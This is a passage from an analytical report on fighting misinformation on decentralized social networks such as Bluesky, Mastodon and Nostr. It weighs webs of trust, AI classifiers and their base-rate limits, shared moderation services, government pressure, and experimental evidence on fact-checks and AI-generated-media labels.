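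Suppose the photo comes from a badly run instance that many others have blocked. Users on the blocking instances are less likely to see it. But the people most exposed to it are on the badly run instance and its neighbors, and blocking also makes a correction from one of the blocking instances less likely to reach them. The simulation can't show how large this effect would be for a real falsehood, because it doesn't model what posts are about and treats each instance as a unit.

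### Mute lists and webs of trust on Nostr

Nostr's specifications define several kinds of signed event that a client can use to filter posts. A mute list names accounts, words, hashtags or threads its owner doesn't want to see, and the owner can publish it or encrypt it. A report flags a post or account for a reason such as nudity, spam or impersonation. The standard reasons don't include falsehood, so someone reporting the polling-station photo would have to choose "other". A label event can attach any tag to a post, which would let a fact-checker mark the photo as false for readers whose clients fetch the label.

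With so many possible sources, a client needs some way to decide whose reports and labels matter. A web of trust scores accounts by their distance from people the reader already follows or trusts. One simple version would be

score(a) = F(a) − M(a)

where F(a) is the number of people the reader follows who also follow account a, and M(a) is the number of them who have muted it. Suppose the client hides posts from strangers who score below 1. A local reporter whom twelve of the reader's contacts follow and one has muted scores 11, so her posts appear. The forger opened an account that morning and scores 0, so the client hides the photo.

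But like Nostr's default feed, this filter would also keep out the voter outside the school, who may score 0 too. The photo can still get through if a well-connected acquaintance believes and reposts it. A web of trust is therefore good at blocking floods of posts from unknown accounts, such as those in the Roska Bridge campaign, until someone finds a way to get follows for fake accounts. It is much less useful against a falsehood that honest people are spreading.

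A client could instead use the score to rank corrections. This resembles the proposal to put notes on posts that a reader's contacts have reported. A warning with familiar names on it might persuade a reader who distrusts official fact-checkers. But someone in the reader's circle would have to notice the fake and label it, which is least likely when everyone in the circle believes it.

### Classifiers and the problem of rare events

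A program could do the checking instead of friends or volunteers. The reader's client, or a server it uses, would run each post through an AI model and warn the reader about suspicious ones. Such a filter works at any hour because it doesn't depend on human raters.

The difficulty is that fabrications are rare among ordinary posts. Let s be the share of fabrications that a detector catches, f the share of other posts that it wrongly flags, and p the share of all posts that are fabrications. The share of its flags that are right is then

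precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fabrications and wrongly flags only 1% of other posts. If one post in 1,000 is a fabrication, then among a million posts the detector flags 900 of the 1,000 fabrications and 9,990 of the 999,000 other posts. Only 900 of its 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are right.

The rate of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody has measured it, but the result doesn't improve much unless fabrications are far more common. Cutting false alarms helps more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of other posts, about 47% of its flags would be right, and at 0.01% about 90% would be. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a labeler that ran the detector on Bluesky's 25 million weekly posts would issue nearly 39,000 labels a day. That is close to the limit of 50,000 a day that *AT-Proto Label Services* gives for independent labelers, which doesn't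 apply to Bluesky's own.

A better design first discards posts that are very unlikely to be relevant. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, did this for CrossNote, a prototype labeler that takes notes X has already published and attaches them to Bluesky posts that make the same claim. It works in three stages:

1. Cheap comparisons of words and meaning discard posts that don't resemble any claim with a note. About 10,700 posts in a million survive.
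2. The program picks the three notes closest in meaning to each surviving post.
3. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judges whether any of the three applies to the post.

In a test in which half of the notes applied, the model was right 96.0% of the time when it attached one. It missed about a third of the notes that applied and wrongly attached 2.7% of the others. If it had judged every post on the network with those error rates, and one post in 1,000 had deserved a note, about 2% of its notes would have been right. On two days of real Bluesky posts, with the first two stages in place, 72.6% were right. In one kind of error, a post complained that "that guy" was sorry only because he got caught, and the model assumed the post meant the celebrity in the note.

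The program costs about $151 per million posts in fees to the model's provider. Checking all of Bluesky would cost about $3,800 a week, so a $500 grant would cover less than a day. A client could instead check only the posts its user sees. For someone who scrolls past 300 posts a day, this would cost about five cents a day, but the provider would also receive a record of what that person reads.

CrossNote would not have helped with the polling-station photo. Arora and colleagues excluded claims that depend on an image or video, including those about AI-generated pictures. This removed nearly half of the distinct claims they had collected. For pictures, looking for copies of an image that somebody has already debunked would be more promising. X already shows a note about one image on other posts that contain the same image. A labeler could do the same, but a person would still have to debunk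 the first copy.

Detectors that look for signs of AI in the image itself can flag it before anyone has debunked it. But they face the full base-rate problem, and they tend to get worse as image generators improve, as Chrysidis and colleagues found on X.

### Smaller models and missing answers

Administrators of small instances might prefer a model of their own. In *Collaborative Content Moderation in the Fediverse*, Zia, Castro and colleagues (2025) trained a separate classifier for each of 50 Mastodon instances, using 128 labeled posts per instance, about as many as a volunteer could label. They measured the results by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1.

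The average score for detecting harmful posts was 0.63, but individual instances ranged from 0.36 to 0.76. About 7.5% of all posts were harmful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 0.48, better than the worst of the local models. When the instances trained their models together, without sharing the labeled posts, the average rose to 0.71.

These classifiers looked for toxic language, which is often visible in the words of a post, but a false claim about a fire can be polite. Most research of this kind concerns toxicity because researchers can find toxicity labels to test against. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), for example, uses Bluesky's "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" labels as its standard. Bluesky has no comparable public record of false posts because its default labeler doesn't mark them.

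Without one, it is easy to mistake agreement for accuracy. Khaialiev (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Disinformation on Mastodon*, gave the same suspicious posts to four language models, which agreed on most of them. But he acknowledges that he had no verified answers to check theirs against. Four models that can't see the school could all conclude that a calm, well-written post about a fire there is credible. To save money, Khaialiev first selected accounts by features such as age, number of followers and posting habits. Such a filter would tend to miss stolen accounts like Gilbert's, which have a normal history.

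Today's best models are much stronger than the ones he used and can search the web, so they could find the election office's denial once it exists. In the first minutes after 7:40, there may not be one yet.

### Will the people who need a filter choose one?

The main objection to reader-chosen filters is that people who believe a falsehood are unlikely to subscribe to a service that would correct it. For example, someone convinced that the election office is lying won't pick a labeler that relies on that office.

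Six of the fifteen Bluesky blocklists with the most subscribers concern politics, with titles such as "MAGA" and "Far right accounts", and those six had 721,792 subscribers in total, according to *Open or Blocked Skies?*. People use these lists to avoid their opponents. Nobody seems to have built a popular filter to catch their own side's mistakes. A reader who has blocked everyone on the other side may even be easier to fool with a fabrication that flatters her views, because the people most eager to debunk it can no longer reply to her.

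Probably the bigger problem is that people who might welcome a warning have no particular reason to subscribe to a labeler in advance. Most people who fall for the polling-station photo will not be committed to any theory about the election. They will have seen a picture of a fire and believed it. To get a warning, they would have had to find and subscribe to a suitable labeler before 7:40 that morning.

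If 1,000 voters on Bluesky believe the photo and subscribe to a fact-checking labeler at the same rate as users subscribe to blocklists (2.52%), about 25 of them will see its label. The real number is probably lower, because believers may be less likely to subscribe and because the 2.52% is spread over thousands of lists.

Supporters reply that a client's developer could turn on a fact-checking labeler by default and let users turn it off. Even if half of the 1,000 believers turned it off, 500 would still see the warning, twenty times as many as before. Mastodon's members already rely on similar defaults, since they get their administrator's blocklist without asking for it.

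Bluesky has some evidence that a default can change what people experience. In October 2025 it began to detect replies that looked toxic, spammy, off-topic or insincere, and to put those from people the reader doesn't follow behind an extra click. Nobody had to subscribe to anything. Bluesky says daily reports of antisocial behavior then fell by about 79%, though reports are only an indirect measure, and these were about antisocial behavior rather than false claims. The same default could also hide a correction. If the software mistook a stranger's blunt "this is fake, I'm standing outside the school" for a hostile reply, most people who saw the photo would miss it.

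Masnick wanted readers to choose among competing judges, but if nearly everyone keeps the default, the client's developer has chosen for them, and on Bluesky that usually means one company. Only the right to leave remains of the original idea. It protects readers whose default labeler is biased or has given in to a government, but people who resent being corrected can also use it, and the more firmly they believe a falsehood, the more likely they are to do so.

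A default fact-checking label would therefore be most useful to people who have only just seen a fabrication and have no stake in it, such as most voters looking at the polling-station photo, and least useful against a conspiracy theory with a loyal following. Bluesky could offer such a label by adding a fourteenth label value or by building in an outside service such as News Detective, but it would then be responsible for judgments about truth that it has so far left to others.

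## The case for shared moderation services

Bluesky has the staff to run a default fact-checking label, but most people who run a Mastodon instance are volunteers with little time to investigate claims. Some researchers and former platform employees therefore want open networks to set up shared institutions that would investigate each claim once and offer the results to every server.

### Missing tools and missing data

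Yoel Roth used to lead Trust and Safety, the Twitter department that dealt with abuse and manipulation. He said in a podcast interview that the services most committed to community control "gave their communities the least technical tools" (Perez, 2025, *Twitter's former Trust and Safety head details the challenges facing decentralized social*). He also thinks nobody has found a way to pay for moderation on federated networks.

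Roth and Lai (2024), in *Securing Federated Platforms*, compared the documented features of twelve platforms and held group interviews with 32 developers, moderators and researchers. Mastodon's moderators had no built-in way to block harmful links, recognize known images automatically or write automated moderation rules. Bluesky had image recognition and automated rules but could not block links.

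The paper is mainly about information operations, in which a few people run many fake accounts to look like a crowd. Their posts need not be false. A Russian troll posing as "Crystal Johnson", a Black woman from New York, wrote posts that were mostly true, and Jack Dorsey, then Twitter's chief executive, retweeted some of them. Ordinary users did no better at spotting fakes. Roth told the podcast that he had once checked hundreds of posts accusing another user of being a bot, and that none of the accusations was right.

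He expects AI to make judging posts by their content even less reliable, because a language model can write as convincingly as a person. Moderators should instead look at behavior, such as one party opening many accounts, automated posting, or activity at hours that suit a different time zone.

### What one server cannot see

Much of the evidence of such behavior is in server logs, and an administrator has full logs only for local users. *Online Safety and the "Great Decentralization"* (Lai and Roth, 2024) describes an easy case, pravda.me, a Mastodon instance in Saint Petersburg that reported over 17,000 active users in 2023 but showed almost no human activity. Any administrator could block the entire instance. A more careful operator would put a few accounts on each of many respectable instances, so that no single administrator would have full logs for all of them.

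Suppose an instance normally gets 4 new accounts a day with throwaway email addresses. If people sign up independently of one another, the daily count has a standard deviation of √4, or 2. An operator who adds 2 fake accounts a day raises the total to about 6, but the administrator would see 6 or more on one day in five even without the fake accounts.

Now suppose the operator does this on 25 instances and their administrators pool the counts. The normal total is 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the fake accounts raise it to 150. Chance alone would produce such a day less than once in 100,000. If b is the normal daily number on each server, a is the number the operator adds and k is the number of servers, the campaign stands out by

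z = k·a / √(k·b) = √k · a/√b

standard deviations. Pooling 25 servers therefore makes it five times as conspicuous. The slow sign-ups that IFTAS reported for Portal Kombat are the kind of pattern that this would help to catch.

Some coordination can be detected without pooling data between hosts. Anyone can search Bluesky's firehose for identical posts, and CheckFirst found the Roska Bridge accounts using public data. But only the host can see the IP addresses its users sign up from. Perez reports that some administrators don't log these addresses, or refuse to look at the logs out of respect for their users' privacy.

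A pooled view reveals which accounts are coordinating but not which posts are false. If one forger posts the burning polling station and sincere neighbors repost it, their accounts will look normal on every server. Roth and Lai accept this limit. They want work on manipulation kept separate from other content moderation so that people can trust it isn't a cover for ideological censorship.

### What the servers would share

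Lai and Roth set out their proposal under the heading "Centralized solutions for decentralized spaces". They would begin with spam and child sexual abuse material, where nearly everyone agrees on what to remove, and leave sensitive political content to each community. Between their two papers, they suggest sharing four kinds of resource:

- **Threat reports.** An administrator who finds a fake account would send its details to the others in a form their software can read.
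- **Detection tools.** Twitter had a system called Botmaker, in which staff wrote simple rules that acted on matching posts within moments. With a common format, moderators on different servers could exchange such rules.
- **Databases of known material.** Large companies already share hashes of terrorist images and videos through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, whose database had more than 2.3 million in 2021.
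- **Staff.** Paid analysts would study pooled data and follow particular operators over time. Even a technically skilled recruit can need months of training.

A database of fact-checked images would be a natural extension of the third item, though Lai and Roth don't propose one. Once a fact-checker had debunked the polling-station photo, every participating server could recognize copies of it. A volunteer would then have to trust each match or spend time reviewing it, as already happens with the terrorism hashes.

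Shared staff would also give large companies someone to talk to. Meta and Google can't deal with thousands of administrators separately, and a propagandist could pose as an administrator to learn what the companies know.

Some server operators want shared moderation services. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes, Imagined Roles, and Governance Boundaries for AI in Decentralized Social Media*, interviewed twenty operators about AI. The operators wanted AI to give early warnings and help servers coordinate, but insisted that people make the decisions and that strict limits apply to their communities' data.

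### What became of IFTAS and ROOST

IFTAS came closest to running such an institution. Its largest pilot scanned posts for child sexual abuse material for eight services with about 450,000 accounts. According to IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025), the system received 3.9 million posts, but the organization could not afford to continue.

In early 2025 IFTAS warned in *Funding Challenges and the Future of Our Work* that it would be unable to pay its bills in April. In March it announced that it was ending the scanning service, its Bluesky labeler and its blocklist tool, FediCheck, whose code it gave away. IFTAS reported in *Staying the Course* that the closures left it with enough money for at least a year.

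IFTAS struggled with participation as well as money. Several hundred moderators signed up for IFTAS Connect, a place to share advice and resources, but few stayed active, and IFTAS closed it after about 18 months.

The parts of IFTAS's work that survived are cheap to run. IFTAS still sends threat reports, such as its advisory on Portal Kombat. One alert from IFTAS (2026) concerned a persona called "oscarolg", with more than 50 accounts observed across different services in a day. IFTAS also publishes blocklists. It is replacing a broken online database with files that administrators can download, which list domains that at least 51%, 66% or 80% of the monitored sources block (*Deprecation Notice*, 2026). Mastodon is building blocklist synchronization into its software with money from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, according to *Trunk & Tidbits, April 2026* (2026).

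ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that makes free moderation software, launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. Its *Introducing Osprey V1.0* describes a rules engine that Discord originally built and that does much the same job as Botmaker. ROOST reported in early 2026 that Osprey was processing over 45 million events a day at Bluesky and that its first set of rules led to more than 100,000 enforcement actions daily. Bluesky's head of Trust and Safety, Aaron Rodericks, credits Osprey with helping the company see state influence operations. Skywatch, an independent labeler, also runs partly on Osprey.

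Blaede (2026) explains in *T&S Across the Fediverse* that ROOST supplies tools but doesn't run moderation services. Each operator keeps its own data, so two operators that install Osprey still can't see each other's logs. Developers are working on a standard that would let operators hand some of their moderation to outside providers, and Blaede hopes that several will compete. But when he asked about thirty people at a fediverse conference whether they were familiar with the field of trust and safety, only two raised their hands.

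ROOST has therefore partly solved Roth's first problem, the lack of tools, but not the second, the lack of shared data. The contrast with IFTAS also fits his complaint about money, because the makers of a finished program spend little when another server installs it, whereas the operators of a scanning service have to pay for computers and staff every month.

### Where control already gathers

Open networks already have shared institutions of a sort, though nobody designed them to be neutral. Bluesky hosts nearly all accounts on the AT Protocol and runs the main App View, relay and client. Mastodon.social had about 2.3 million registered accounts in January 2025, roughly a quarter of the total FediDB later counted for Mastodon. Every instance also depends on a hosting company and a domain registrar, either of which can take it offline.

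Apple and Google add another layer of control by requiring social media apps in their stores to have moderation, according to *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation*, by Laurens Hof of Fediverse Report. Moderating a whole network is expensive and Bluesky's labels are free, so almost all other clients use them too. A relay outside the United States would not on its own make the network independent of the US government. *Last Week in Bluesky* (2025) points out that users would also need an App View outside the country, and whoever ran it would have to pay for moderation.

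Governments can use such a position to restrict what people see, as Bluesky's country labelers show. In March 2025 Turkish police arrested Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and a leading opposition politician. As protests spread and people moved from X to Bluesky, Turkish authorities ordered Bluesky to block 44 accounts, citing national security and public order. Between 14 and 17 April the company's Turkish labeler hid 18 accounts and 2 posts from users in Turkey.

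The totals for 2025 from Singh and colleagues look small, but the targets differed.

| Country labeler | Labels on posts | Labels on accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 66 | 2 | 68 |
| Turkey | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Brazil | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A label on an account hides everything its owner posts, so Turkey's 31 labels may have suppressed far more speech than Germany's 68.

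The restrictions are easy to avoid. Hof found no other client that applied the country labelers, so a reader in Istanbul could see the hidden accounts by switching apps. Because labels are public, anyone can also list what each government wanted hidden. But most people never install a second client, and a government can limit an account's reach without stopping every reader. Bluesky also had a reason to comply, since Turkey might otherwise have banned the whole app.

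Legal pressure on Bluesky is growing. Global Dating Insights' *Bluesky publishes first transparency report for 2025* reports that the company received 1,470 legal requests, up from 238 the year before, although these came from lawyers and police as well as regulators. A law can also make an app unavailable without targeting any particular post. When Mississippi's age-check law took effect in August 2025, Bluesky blocked access from the state because it had not yet built the system the law required. In December, it restored access for adults willing to verify their age.

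### What the law asks of a small server

The EU's main law on online platforms, the Digital Services Act (DSA), assumes that somebody is in charge. Gürtler (2025), in *Unpacking the Fediverse*, concludes that the DSA treats each instance as a separate hosting service or platform. Small and micro enterprises are exempt from some of the more demanding duties. This exemption covers most instances and, as of early 2025, the company behind mastodon.social. Even a tiny host must offer a way to report illegal content.

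The strictest rules start at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Gürtler shows that this count is ambiguous on a federated network. If a post from a small instance gets likes from ten people on mastodon.social and ten on Meta's social network Threads, a regulator could count twenty users, or forty if it counts each person both where they have their account and on the small instance.

None of this obliges an administrator to correct the polling-station photo. The DSA's removal rules cover illegal content, and a picture isn't illegal merely because it is false, though some countries forbid lies meant to keep people from voting.

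Legal work is still a reason for small servers to seek shared help. Taylor Wessing's *Beyond the tech giants* (2025) reports that EU regulators have begun to coordinate on smaller platforms' duties to protect minors, and that only micro and small firms are exempt from those duties. Britain's Online Safety Act also applies to small services, but IFTAS dropped its planned guidance on the Act, along with legal support, when it cut back in 2025. Kollmann's *Announcing new Terms of Service for our servers* (2026) reports that Mastodon's own company discussed the DSA with Germany's regulator and may one day offer legal advice to other administrators, though the company stresses that it cannot dictate rules to their servers.

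Gürtler would go further and have instances coordinate the removal of illegal content, while conceding that this runs counter to the principle of decentralization.

### The case for having no chokepoint

People who want a network that resists censorship see Turkey as the typical case, and they think a shared moderation service would give the next government a more convenient place to send its orders. Turkey cited public order in its orders, but it could as easily have claimed that the protesters' posts were false. A central body that labels falsehoods would find that kind of order harder to refuse than a body that had never judged whether posts were true.

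A good charter offers limited protection. The staff live under some government's laws, and that government can threaten them, fine them or cut off their funding. An owner can do the same damage without a government order. Many people joined these networks because Twitter changed hands and its new owner changed the rules. A trustworthy hub run by Roth's analysts could also get new managers, and by then thousands of servers might depend on it.

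Pooled logs are even more dangerous. If a poll worker posts a genuine photo of officials turning voters away, the hub's records could help police find her. Roth and Lai acknowledge that these logs would be an obvious target for intruders. They suggest limiting who can search them, recording every search and exchanging hashed identifiers instead of email addresses. These measures would help against a thief or a nosy moderator, but not much against a court that orders the hub to search its own records.

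Shared blocklists can be misused even without government involvement. One of the paper's interviewees warned that bad actors could use the same channels to spread lists of marginalized people they want to silence. At the conference Blaede attended, Evan Prodromou, a co-author of the ActivityPub standard, said that political dissidents and LGBTQ communities were used to moderating by hand when they came to the fediverse, because automated systems elsewhere had worked against them. For these users, the lack of moderation tools that Roth complains about is partly a form of protection.

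Openness would make abuse easier to detect, but it creates a conflict that Roth and Lai call "potentially irreconcilable". Outsiders need evidence to check why the hub flagged an account, but the account's owner can use the same evidence to avoid detection next time. If the hub keeps the evidence secret, users have to take its decisions on trust, which many of them joined these networks to avoid.

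Nostr is the fullest application of this reasoning because it has no default moderator. Someone who can be imprisoned for a post may reasonably tolerate a lot of propaganda to use such a network.

### Facts and values

Roth and others who favor shared services reply that if nobody builds a central service deliberately, one will emerge unplanned. Lai and Roth quote the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who points out that the cost of fighting spam helped Google and Microsoft dominate email, even though anyone can run a mail server. The spread of Bluesky's free labels to other clients suggests that moderation on decentralized networks is becoming concentrated in the same way.

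There is little evidence on how much a shared hub would achieve. Interviews can show what moderators lack, but not how many campaigns pooled logs would catch or how many readers those campaigns would otherwise mislead. The Roska Bridge accounts had almost no audience, and stolen accounts like Gilbert's are a better argument for sharing because each looks normal to its own host.

The two sides also disagree about whether a voluntary service would stay voluntary, and the censorship-resistance camp seems to have the better evidence. Operators readily adopt whatever saves them work, such as a free labeler or a ready-made blocklist, while IFTAS Connect, which asked moderators for their time, had trouble keeping them. Because operators rarely reconsider what they have adopted, the services most likely to succeed are also the most likely to become chokepoints.

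Better data would not settle everything, because both sides point to real harms, and people who agree on every fact can still differ over which harm they would rather risk. Roth gives the example of doxxing, the publication of someone's private details. The victim's own filters may hide the post from her, but she is still in danger from everyone who can see it, and he thinks somebody should be responsible for protecting her whichever app she uses. A fabricated video that accuses a named poll worker of fraud raises the same problem. Those who put the dissident first would answer that any office able to protect the poll worker across all apps could also use that power to silence the dissident.

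The choice is less stark for some services than for others. Administrators can ignore a threat report, and a downloaded blocklist keeps working if its publisher closes or comes under pressure. A compulsory label from a single provider has neither advantage. If forty fake accounts on thirty instances posted the burning polling station, IFTAS could warn all thirty administrators, and each could check the accounts before acting. If a government later pressed IFTAS to list a protester's instance as a threat, the administrators could refuse to block it, unless they had set their software to apply the list automatically.

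## Whether corrections change what people believe

A note, a label or a threat report can only inform people. To test whether that changes what they believe, researchers typically show people a false claim in an online survey, show a random half of them a correction as well, and compare how strongly the two groups believe the claim. The results should carry over to open networks fairly well, since a sentence reads much the same in a Mastodon client as in X's app. But survey participants have to look at the correction, whereas people scrolling through a feed may skip it, so the effects below are probably larger than they would be on a real network.

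### How far belief falls

Researchers usually give the size of an effect in standard deviations:

d = (mean belief without the correction − mean belief with it) / standard deviation of belief

If d is 0.39 and the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the correction believes the claim less strongly than 65% of the people who didn't see it.

The figure of 0.39 is an estimate for false claims about science, and it came out of a dispute. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin pooled the results of many experiments and concluded that attempts to debunk such claims were on average unsuccessful. Their pooled effect was 0.11, small enough to be due to chance. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this average mixed how much belief fell after a correction with how much of the falsehood's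 influence remained, which was included with a minus sign.

Suppose people put the chance of a fire at the polling station at 10% before they see an AI-generated photo, 60% after they see it and 30% after a correction. Belief has fallen by 30 points but is still 20 points above its original level. The correction undid three fifths of the photo's effect, but averaging +30 and −20 gives 5, which makes the correction look like a failure. In *Meaningless Means #4*, Simmons (2025) likens this to averaging the pounds a dieter lost with the pounds the dieter failed to lose. When he separated the two quantities, he got 0.48 for the fall in belief and −0.39 for the excess belief that remained.

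In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) answer that they never said corrections had no effect. They used "debunk" to mean eliminating a misconception, not merely weakening it, and only 28% of the experiments had measured both quantities. They estimate the fall in belief at 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. They also found signs that studies of ineffective corrections tend to go unpublished, in which case 0.39 is too high. The critics are right that the pooled average misled readers. But the two sides hardly disagree about the data, in which corrections lower belief but leave a good part of the falsehood's influence intact.

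The effect of corrections varies a lot with the subject. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* cites an older meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.35 (a d of about 0.75), with weaker results for political claims. Belief in conspiracy theories is harder to change. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled 56 samples with 27,996 people and found an average effect of 0.16.

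People can also accept a correction without changing their minds about anything else. *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports experiments in Belarus, Estonia, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine. Fact-checks reduced belief in pro-Kremlin falsehoods, mainly in Russia and Ukraine, but had no effect on which side people supported. This hardly matters for the polling-station photo, because a voter who learns that the school isn't on fire can vote there even if she still distrusts the election office.

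### How long the effect lasts

Fact-checks tested simultaneously in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom lowered belief in false claims by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale. The improvement was still detectable two weeks later, according to the literature review in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026). By contrast, Carey, Guess and colleagues found in *The ephemeral effects of fact-checks on COVID-19 misperceptions* that fact-checks in the United States, Britain and Canada reduced the misperceptions they targeted, but the gains disappeared within weeks.

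Newer evidence also points to rapid decay. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) describes two experiments that followed 6,983 people. Fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects had largely faded within two weeks. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, the second experiment dealt with two misleading claims, about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and Kamala Harris's position on police funding. Brief reminders of the correction made its effect last significantly longer, without people having to reread the whole fact-check.

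The form of a correction also affects how long it lasts. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* found that corrections lasted longest when they repeated the false headline beside the true one, mostly because people were better at recognizing later that they had seen a correction. Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, retested 471 people after one or four weeks. Working actively with a graph made the fact-checks more effective in the long run, but didn't stop people from drifting back toward their old beliefs.

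A correction of the polling-station photo needs to last only until the polls close. A lasting correction matters more when a fabricated video accuses a named poll worker of fraud, since her neighbors may remember the accusation for years. In that case, a community note has an advantage over a filter that hides posts, because it repeats the falsehood together with the facts and reminds everyone who returns to the post, if their client displays the note.

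### Whether corrections backfire

Most studies since 2010 have failed to reproduce the "backfire effect", in which people believe a falsehood more firmly after reading a correction. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported the effect in some people in 2010, and it became a popular argument against fact-checking.

Wack, Allan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*, looked for a backfire effect, in which a fact-check makes people more likely to believe a false claim, under conditions that should have favored it. They showed people in the United States, France and South Africa true and false posts about the 2024 Paris Olympics, on heated subjects such as transgender athletes, and questioned them again after the Games. In the final sample of 680, people who had seen a fact-check of a false claim were no more likely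 to believe the claim (d = 0.048, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

However, they were slightly more likely to think that their fellow citizens believed it (d = 0.125). This could matter in an election, because a voter who knows there is no fire may still expect her neighbors to stay home. But the effect is small, and neither result is a good reason to withhold a note or label.

### Viewers who know that a video is fake

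Most of these experiments used written claims. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested deepfakes, videos in which AI makes people appear to do or say things they never did. In two experiments, Americans watched a fictional local official admit to taking a bribe. In a third, British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a specific warning that it was a deepfake. In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

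Clark and Lewandowsky also filmed real versions with the same scripts. The table shows the share of participants in the second and third experiments who judged the person guilty based on the video.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribery, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | Not tested | 56.0% |
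| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | Not tested | 78.9% |

The specific warning cut the first figure by almost half. But in a control group that watched the bribery video with noise over the incriminating words, only 10.4% judged Carter guilty. The video still influenced some people who believed the warning. Of the 52 people in the first experiment who read the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake, 28 still judged Carter guilty because of what he said in it.

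Two limitations weaken this evidence somewhat. Only 34 people saw the bribery deepfake with a specific warning in the second experiment, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 64%. Carter was also fictional, so participants may have judged Carter guilty within the story even if they believed the warning, just as people watching a crime film consider the villain guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky concede that they can't rule out an explanation of this kind.

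Other studies of reputations give mixed results. *Did he or didn't he?* found that a retracted accusation still slightly affected people's impressions of the accused in one experiment, but had no detectable effect in two others. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, an article on the psychology news site PsyPost, describes a study in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but didn't repair the damage to the politicians' reputations. Most of the bad feeling had faded by the end of the week anyway. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, which used a video of someone accusing another person of a crime, suggests that attacking the supposed witness doesn't help either.

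This evidence suggests that filters that cover or hide a post would help the poll worker in the fabricated fraud video more than filters that put a badge beside it. People in the experiments had to watch the deepfake after reading the warning, but a reader whose client covers the video can choose not to watch it.

One explanation for the lingering influence is that people judge from a mental picture of what happened, and a retraction doesn't fully remove the old information from it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports support for this account from an experiment with 435 participants. The account suggests that a correction should supply the missing part of the story. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, also concludes that debunking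 works best when it gives a detailed reason. A community note can explain that the photo is AI-made and link to a picture of the open polling station, while a label on the AT Protocol has room for little more than "false".

### "Made with AI" and "false"

A "made with AI" label indicates how a picture was produced but not whether its message is false. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with stronger ones in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw a social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

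| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | First | −0.14 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 |
| Altered, and could mislead people | Second | −0.28 |
| Generated with AI, and could mislead people | Second | −0.34 |

All of the labels reduced belief. "Manipulated" reduced it significantly more than "AI-Generated" did, but the gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" was too small to rule out chance. The labels differed more in how they affected people's stated willingness to share or like the post. "AI-Generated" had almost no effect on either, while "False" and "Manipulated" reduced both.

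Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants only misleading images, so their results can't show how an AI label affects true content. For text, they cite research in which an AI label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate, because readers assumed that AI had invented the whole story. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found, in a sample designed to represent British adults, that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had little other effect.

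Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. They gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label saying the author was an expert AI model, some saw one saying it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The labels did not significantly change this effect, how accurate people thought the argument was, or how willing they were to share it, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it.

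The word "expert" may have made the AI sound more trustworthy. The material also differed. Readers can judge an argument about college athletes without knowing who wrote it, but a picture of a burning school is evidence of a fire only if it is a real photograph. If this difference explains the results, signed provenance and compulsory AI marks should help most with fabricated photos and videos, and do little against a persuasive false argument. They could do harm when AI-assisted text is true, as with the voter who asked Claude to translate her report that there was no fire.

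Labelers and notes can go further and call the claim false. Based on the evidence from images, the best label would state both that AI made the picture and that it could mislead people.

### Posts that carry no label

Most falsehoods on an open network will never get a correction, and correcting some may make the others look more credible. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) named this the "implied truth effect" after finding that warnings on some false headlines made people rate the unmarked ones as more accurate.

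A reader who takes silence as a good sign isn't being foolish. Let p be the share of claims that are false and c the share of false claims that get a label, and assume that no true claim gets one. The chance that an unlabeled claim is false is then

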